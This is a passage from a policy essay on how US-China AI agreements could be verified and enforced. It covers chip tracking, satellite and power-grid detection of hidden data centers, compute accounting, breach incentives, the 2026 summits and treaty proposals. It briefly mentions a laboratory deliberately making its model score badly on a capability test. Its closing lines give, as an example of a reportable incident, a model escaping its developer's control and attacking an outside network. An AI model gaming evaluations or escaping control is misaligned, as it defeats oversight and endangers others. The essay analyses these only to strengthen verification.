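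Cooperation should considerably improve the odds of detecting a breach. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed an agreement called Plan A, under which the United States and China would open their chipmakers' and buyers' records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's forecast that the two countries could then locate 98.5% of existing chips. But the group said in *Additional research for Plan A* that it was substantially uncertain about covert projects.

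Whether 98.5% is enough depends on what the agreement limits. Epoch AI's central estimate implies that China has about 2 million H100 equivalents, so the missing 1.5% would be about 30,000. Based on the figures in Scher and colleagues' treaty draft, that many chips working together would need about 40 days to complete a training run 100 times larger than the draft allows. The AI Futures Project calculated that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with its hidden chips. The gap is therefore tolerable if the agreement is meant only to prevent such an advantage, but it is too large for a strict cap on training.

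### Finding the data centers

Satellites are good at finding large data centers. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four of the smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, while a 1-megawatt site can use the same equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. These results come from a single study of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

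Satellite images also show construction, which gives other states months of warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of sites in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates with their owners' announcements and finds discrepancies. But the images can't show which chips a site contains, or whether they are used to train a model or to run one for customers.

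Electricity records might reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues' draft would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster uses about 26 kilowatts around the clock, roughly the same as 20 American homes. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. Most of them use far less power at night, so a steady load stands out. Of 796 measured buildings, only six averaged more than 50 kilowatts and had a nearly constant load.

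Koopmanschap and Barten were more pessimistic about small sites, because a load of 100 kilowatts is ordinary among the millions of mid-size commercial customers. Parshall's results suggest that the steadiness of a cluster's load identifies it better than the load's size does, at least where the cluster has its own meter. Utilities already use similar methods. BC Hydro in Canada compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80%.

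Where a cluster shares a meter with a larger business, inspectors would have to visit. Parshall calculated how many visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a covert network. In many cases the number was of the same order of magnitude as the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections the American government carries out each year. The number is manageable because inspectors need to find only one site. If a network had 100 sites, visiting a random 3% of the possible locations would give a 95% chance of finding one, provided the inspectors recognized it. With ten sites, they would have to visit 26% for the same chance.

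These figures are for the American grid. Steady loads are probably more common in China, where industry uses about two-thirds of the electricity. China would also have to share detailed records of which factories and bases use power and when, and Coe and Vaynman thought this sort of exposure would stop an agreement.

### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips have been used for. In compute accounting, a data center's operator records every job, inspectors check the records, and the operator shows that too little computing time is left over for a forbidden run.

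The check has to be very thorough if the limit is low. Scher and colleagues' draft sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations. A training run of that size takes about 281,000 chip-hours on H100s at full speed, and a site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors would have to account for 99.6% of the site's chip-hours to rule out one extra run of that size. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷. The site would need almost four months for a run that large, so even a crude monthly check would be enough. A higher limit is therefore easier to verify, but it also permits models that are closer to being dangerous.

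Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check the records:

- Security features inside the chips could log their own activity. These could offer the most detail, but each side would have to trust that the chips had no hidden flaws, and operators might have to replace older ones.
- Devices on the network could record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job. Operators could add some versions to existing hardware.
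- Sensors could measure power use, while inspectors reran parts of the declared jobs on a separate computer that both sides trusted.

Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around all three until researchers solve several open problems. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of attached device in less than two years, and the AI Futures Project estimates one to two years for the technology in its plan. The cost looks modest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about Plan A, say the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

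Until the devices are ready, inspectors can take their place. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing them alongside employees at laboratories and data centers, where they could examine equipment and ask questions. But they would see far more than a well-designed device would report, so inspection, though ready first, is the hardest method for a rival to accept.

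### People who know

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might talk. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so. With 20 employees, and AI agents doing the rest of the work, the chance would be 18%. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple and ready to use, but they could not say how well the programs would work, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Georgiou's prosecution in Greece, a democracy in the European Union, shows how much protection whistleblowers might need.

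Witnesses matter most for limits on research, which Scher and colleagues' draft includes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds AI research harder to detect than earlier weapons programs, because its only easily noticed inputs are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few of them. The paper suggests interviewing researchers, perhaps with an official from their own country present to prevent abuse. It also considers lie detectors, whose results would be too unreliable to prove a breach but could help inspectors decide where to look next.

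### Making a breach easier to see

None of these sources gives a single figure for p, and the right figure would differ for a giant data center and a small research team. Combining three independent methods that each have a 40% chance of detecting a breach raises the chance to 78%. But if each also has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. The parties could respond to a single alarm by asking questions or visiting the site, and impose penalties only when several kinds of evidence agree.

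Wagman argued that perfect verification is impossible, and that cheating only has to be detectable and carry consequences serious enough to make compliance worthwhile. An agreement can also define cheating as failing to do something on a known date, which is why bond payments are easy to monitor. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly have to open each declared data center to inspectors on a fixed day every month. A refusal would be as obvious as a missed payment. Baker and colleagues note that, in nuclear agreements, other parties can presume a state has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate.

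Detecting breaches at undeclared sites requires further measures, such as a right to inspect any suspicious building at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had that right since 1997, but none used it in the first 25 years, partly because a request amounts to a public accusation. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by choosing some buildings at random, so that an inspection would not imply an accusation.

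## How current AI commitments and proposals measure up

Random visits and fixed inspection days would make a breach of an AI agreement easier to detect. Whether they would prevent one also depends on what the state would gain from it and the penalties it would face, so the chance of detection, the gain and the penalties have to be assessed together.

### One breach worked through

Suppose a state gains 10 for every month it trains a forbidden model before the other parties respond. If detection takes six months, the gain (G) is 60. The other parties have a 50% chance of detecting the breach. If they do, the state loses 40 in future cooperation (V), 30 from sanctions (S) and 10 from harm at home (H). It has pledged no assets (K = 0). Its expected loss is 0.5 × 80 = 40, which is less than its gain, so it breaks the agreement. These illustrative numbers replace those in the earlier example.

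Better inspections then cut the detection lag to three months and raise the chance of detection to 80%. The gain falls to 30 and the expected loss rises to 64, so the state complies. Either improvement would have been enough by itself, although the higher chance of detection alone would have left a thin margin, with an expected loss of 64 against a gain of 60.

Now suppose the forbidden model gives the state a decisive lead. The state no longer needs the others' restraint, so V falls to 0. The others dare impose only light sanctions, so S falls to 10. Even with the better inspections, the expected loss is only 0.8 × 20 = 16, and the state breaks the agreement again. Certain detection would raise the loss to only 20. Faster detection could still keep the state in the agreement, but inspectors would have to catch a breach within about seven weeks, before the gain passed 16.

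Pledging assets would also work. With the better inspections, a pledge worth 17.5 would raise the expected loss to 30, equal to the gain. If detection stayed slow and unreliable, the pledge would have to be worth 100.

| Situation | Gain | Chance of detection | Loss if detected | Expected loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow detection | 60 | 50% | 80 | 40 | Breach |
| Fast detection | 30 | 80% | 80 | 64 | Compliance |
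| Fast detection, decisive lead | 30 | 80% | 20 | 16 | Breach |
| Fast detection, decisive lead, pledge of 17.5 | 30 | 80% | 37.5 | 30 | Compliance |
| Slow detection, decisive lead, pledge of 100 | 60 | 50% | 120 | 60 | Compliance |

These pledges are probably too small, because a decisive lead would be worth much more than 10 a month. If the lead added 100 to the gain from a breach, the pledge needed with fast detection would be 142.5. But a state can't know beforehand that a breach will bring it such a lead. If detection were fast, it would comply even without a pledge, as long as it put its chance of getting such a lead below about 23%.

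### A channel for incidents

As the September summit in Washington began, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit changed little. The two governments set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

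Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security, which would at least have provided a criterion. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that nobody had explained what notice each side would give the other.

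Neither government promised to limit anything, so building a more powerful system would not be a breach. Failing to report an incident could be, but the other government would struggle to prove it without a definition of an incident or a deadline for reporting one, just as a lender would struggle to prove a missed payment under a loan contract with no payment date.

The two governments agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Researchers use the term for systems far beyond human ability, while the White House uses it for AI in general. It is therefore unclear even whether a promise about "super intelligence" would cover ordinary chatbots or only systems that nobody has built yet.

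The channel would do little to detect cheating, since a state with a forbidden project would not disclose it there, but it could reduce false alarms. If a Chinese data center suddenly drew twice its usual power, Beijing could explain why before Washington concluded that a secret training run had begun. In the worked case with slow detection, the expected loss from a breach falls from 40 to 32 when there is a 10% chance of a false alarm. An explanation that the other side could check would reverse some of that drop.

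Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. According to Wu, the September summit also produced an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The memorandum may make such refusals rarer, but China's one-page statement gave few details.

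American officials also signaled that they did not want the talks to lead to binding limits. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, as saying that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### Guardrails without a definition

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that both favored at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology.

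The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it mentions neither guardrails nor a promise about military AI. The public knows of that promise mainly from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. If only one side has described a promise, the other can later deny making it or say it meant something else.

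Bessent gave more than one version of the promise. AsiaOne reported him saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that attacked a single truck without human approval would break the first but perhaps not the second. Neither version defines "involved", so an officer who approves a target every 18 seconds would count as involved in every decision.

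China and the United States made an earlier, narrower promise. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Few leaders would want to give up that decision anyway, so the gain from breaking the promise (G) is close to zero and it needs almost no enforcement.

With conventional weapons, G could be large, because a force that doesn't wait for human approval may react faster than its enemy. The temptation to break the promise would be greatest in a war between the two countries. By then each would have lost the other's cooperation and would probably be under every sanction the other could impose, so V and S would be close to zero when the promise mattered most. Neither side could easily tell from the wreckage whether a human had approved an attack.

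The harm a government would suffer at home from breaking its commitment might be a slightly stronger deterrent. A 2012 Pentagon directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and officers trained under such a rule might object to abandoning it. But that restraint existed before Shenzhen, and other governments have little way to check whether it survives in wartime.

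### The trade truce around the talks

The trade deals surrounding the AI talks are more credible. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum on the presidents' meeting in May, describes how the United States had eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while China suspended its export controls on rare earths until November. Each side had given the other something valuable that it could later take back, so each had a reason to keep to the deal.

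These deals reward good conduct in trade, though, and neither side has tied them to limits on AI. They are also short, with the trade truce ending on January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In the model by Mateos-Planas and colleagues, a promise that covered only the next quarter barely helped a government with five-year debt. A truce that the leaders renew for two months at a time would reassure a state planning several years of restraint just as little.

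The chips may also provide less leverage than they seem to. AsiaOne reported that Bessent described the H200 as the most advanced chip China could buy under license and said that Chinese companies had ordered few, because China was building up its own chip industry. If so, a threat to stop selling H200s would add little to V. The United States could offer something more valuable, such as the rented computing power it restricted days before the Shenzhen meeting, but it would then risk Chinese firms using that computing power to prepare a breach.

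### What companies have offered

Some restraint has come from AI companies acting alone. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September and that Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development. Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A foreign government benefits from such a slowdown without promising anything, so it can't lose the benefit by breaking a promise. The companies can also speed up again whenever they like.

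The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, is a voluntary pact with AI companies. No foreign state is a party to it, so the United States and China have not promised each other anything under it. It could still help with a later treaty if it got companies used to telling the government about their largest training runs, because the government would have to declare those runs to the treaty's other parties.

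The parties to the accord made it voluntary, and so gave up an advantage that companies have over states in making credible commitments. Companies lack sovereign immunity, so a court can enforce a contract or a statute against them. If Congress wrote the same commitments into law, a company that broke them could face fines and lawsuits. A foreign government would then have somewhat more reason to expect American restraint to last, although Congress could repeal the law.

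On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

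Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of what comes next is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a limit would forbid scores below some number until a laboratory had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

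Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

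Kaplan's last objection describes a kind of dilution, in which a laboratory technically keeps its promise while the promise loses its value. A laboratory at the limit could stop improving its model's predictions of text but keep making the model better at writing software or running experiments. A laboratory could also deliberately make its model predict badly during a test.

A cap on computing power can include the computing power used for reinforcement learning, but it becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. The two measures fail for different reasons, so an agreement that used both would be harder to game than one that used either alone.

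Altman and Brockman's proposal would also need penalties. If one laboratory exceeded a limit, the others could punish it by abandoning their own limits, which would restart the race. They could instead sign a contract that imposes fines, but competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, so they would probably need a government's approval. A pact among American laboratories also would not bind Chinese developers.

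### A treaty that binds only when the danger is high

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and puts forward its own, a "conditional AI safety treaty". Under the treaty, states would require rigorous oversight of any AI development above a threshold of computing power. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

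Such a treaty should be easier to sign than a permanent cap, because it might never require a state to stop. It resembles Grossman and Van Huyck's loan, on which the government owes a lot in some circumstances and nothing in others. But the large loan payment falls due in a good year, when the country can best afford it. The treaty would require a state to stop when a model was close to being dangerous, which might also be when the model was close to giving its owner a decisive lead. A state could comply for years while audits were only a small burden, then first be seriously tempted to break the treaty when V and S had lost most of their effect.

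An audit could also reduce the temptation to cheat. In the earlier example based on Ikaxas's model, a government became tempted when its estimate of the risk of losing control fell from 20% to 5%. If auditors persuaded it that the risk was 20% after all, it would again prefer to stop as long as its rival did. This works only if the government believes the auditors and the danger they found is loss of control. If they reported that a model was extremely good at finding flaws in a rival's defenses, some officials would want the model even more.

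It therefore matters who the auditors work for. If each country's institute mainly checked domestic developers, its government could press it to approve a model the country wanted. Kenya's escrow accounts, held at a Kenyan bank, had a similar weakness. Auditors from a rival country would be harder to influence, but a government would be more reluctant to let them in.

### A treaty that stops the race

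The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would impose limits from the start. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI applications. The limits would stay until developers could proceed without the dangers the draft is meant to prevent.

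The cap is very low. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used roughly twenty times that much computing power to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Because states could keep using much stronger models than the cap now allows them to train, exceeding it slightly would gain them almost nothing. To get ahead, a cheater would have to exceed the cap many times over, which requires more chips or more time and gives inspectors a better chance of noticing. This advantage of a low cap would fade as algorithms improved.

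The draft supplies more terms of the compliance condition than any of the summit agreements:

- Chip tracking, inspections and protection for whistleblowers would raise p and shorten the detection lag.
- Each side would have the other's restraint to lose, which is the largest part of V.
- Members could respond to a violation with penalties that begin with trade restrictions and could end with force.
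- Members would have to ban the forbidden research in their own laws, so a secret project would also break domestic law. That adds to H where courts and prosecutors are independent.

But a state would have few assets to forfeit automatically, because its chips would stay on its own territory. In the worked case, the draft would probably detect breaches about fast enough to deter an ordinary one. It would be much less secure against a breach that promised a decisive lead, unless inspectors caught it within weeks or the other members were willing to use force. The stronger kinds of chip custody that Scher and colleagues left out of the draft could help fill this gap.

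Scher and colleagues think that states could carry out the agreement with current technology, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. The summits are evidence that it is missing. A president who says he will not allow strong regulation is far from accepting foreign inspectors in American data centers.

### The commitments compared

The table puts the agreements that exist alongside those that people have only proposed.

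| Agreement or proposal | Who makes the promise | What they promise | What it adds to the compliance condition | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September summit | United States and China | A dialogue and an incident channel | Perhaps fewer false alarms | Any limit on AI |
| November summit | The two presidents, by American accounts | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | Perhaps a little H | Definitions, inspections and penalties |
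| White House accord | AI companies | Voluntary commitments | Nothing between states | A foreign party and legal force |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Laboratories that join | To show safeguards before passing capability limits | A measure that could raise p, if it resists gaming | Penalties and Chinese developers |
| Conditional treaty | States | Audits, and a pause if risks are unacceptable | Higher p for declared projects | Assets forfeited if a state refuses to pause |
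| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | The United States, China and other members | A low cap on training and a ban on dangerous research | High p, a short detection lag, V, S and some H | Assets pledged before a dispute, and political support |

The existing agreements require little, and breaking them would carry little penalty, as we would expect from Eaton and colleagues' theory of lending. The stronger proposals would require governments to give up a great deal, and governments have not signed any of them.

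### Whether weak first steps are worth taking

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete with each other, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. On that view, the summit language is vague because the two sides agree on so little. It may even do harm if leaders can point to "guardrails" and feel less pressure to build any.

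A vague promise also provides little information about whether a government can be trusted. Investors could learn from a government's payments because each had an amount and a date. Nobody will be able to say in 2028 whether China and the United States have kept to minimum guardrails, so neither can earn trust by doing so. Keeping a small promise that outsiders could check would still be weak evidence of how either country would behave when a decisive lead was at stake, as Downs and Jones's argument about separate reputations implies.

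Defenders of the summits can reasonably reply that states need officials and routines before they can enforce anything. A contributor to DigiChina's forum called the start of institution-building one of the May summit's profound but less noticed achievements. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy can.

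That effort matters because so much now depends on Trump and Xi. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that while they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Officials who have spent years running an incident channel are more likely to remain after a change of leader, and they would know whom to call if satellite images showed an undeclared data center.

The Cold War offers some support for starting with small agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and in May 1972 they signed their first limits on strategic weapons. The modest agreements did not prevent the stricter ones, though they may not have caused them. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in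 1962, and that fear could explain both the hotline and the test ban.

The case for the incident channel is therefore stronger than the case for the guardrails, because the channel can be useful before either side trusts the other, and the two sides could tighten its requirements without a new treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could define a reportable incident as, for example, any case in which a model escapes its developer's control and attacks an outside computer network, and require a report within 72 hours. They could also agree to answer test messages on a fixed schedule, as Washington and Moscow have long done on their hotline. A government could still hide an incident, but the other side would notice a missed test message the same day.
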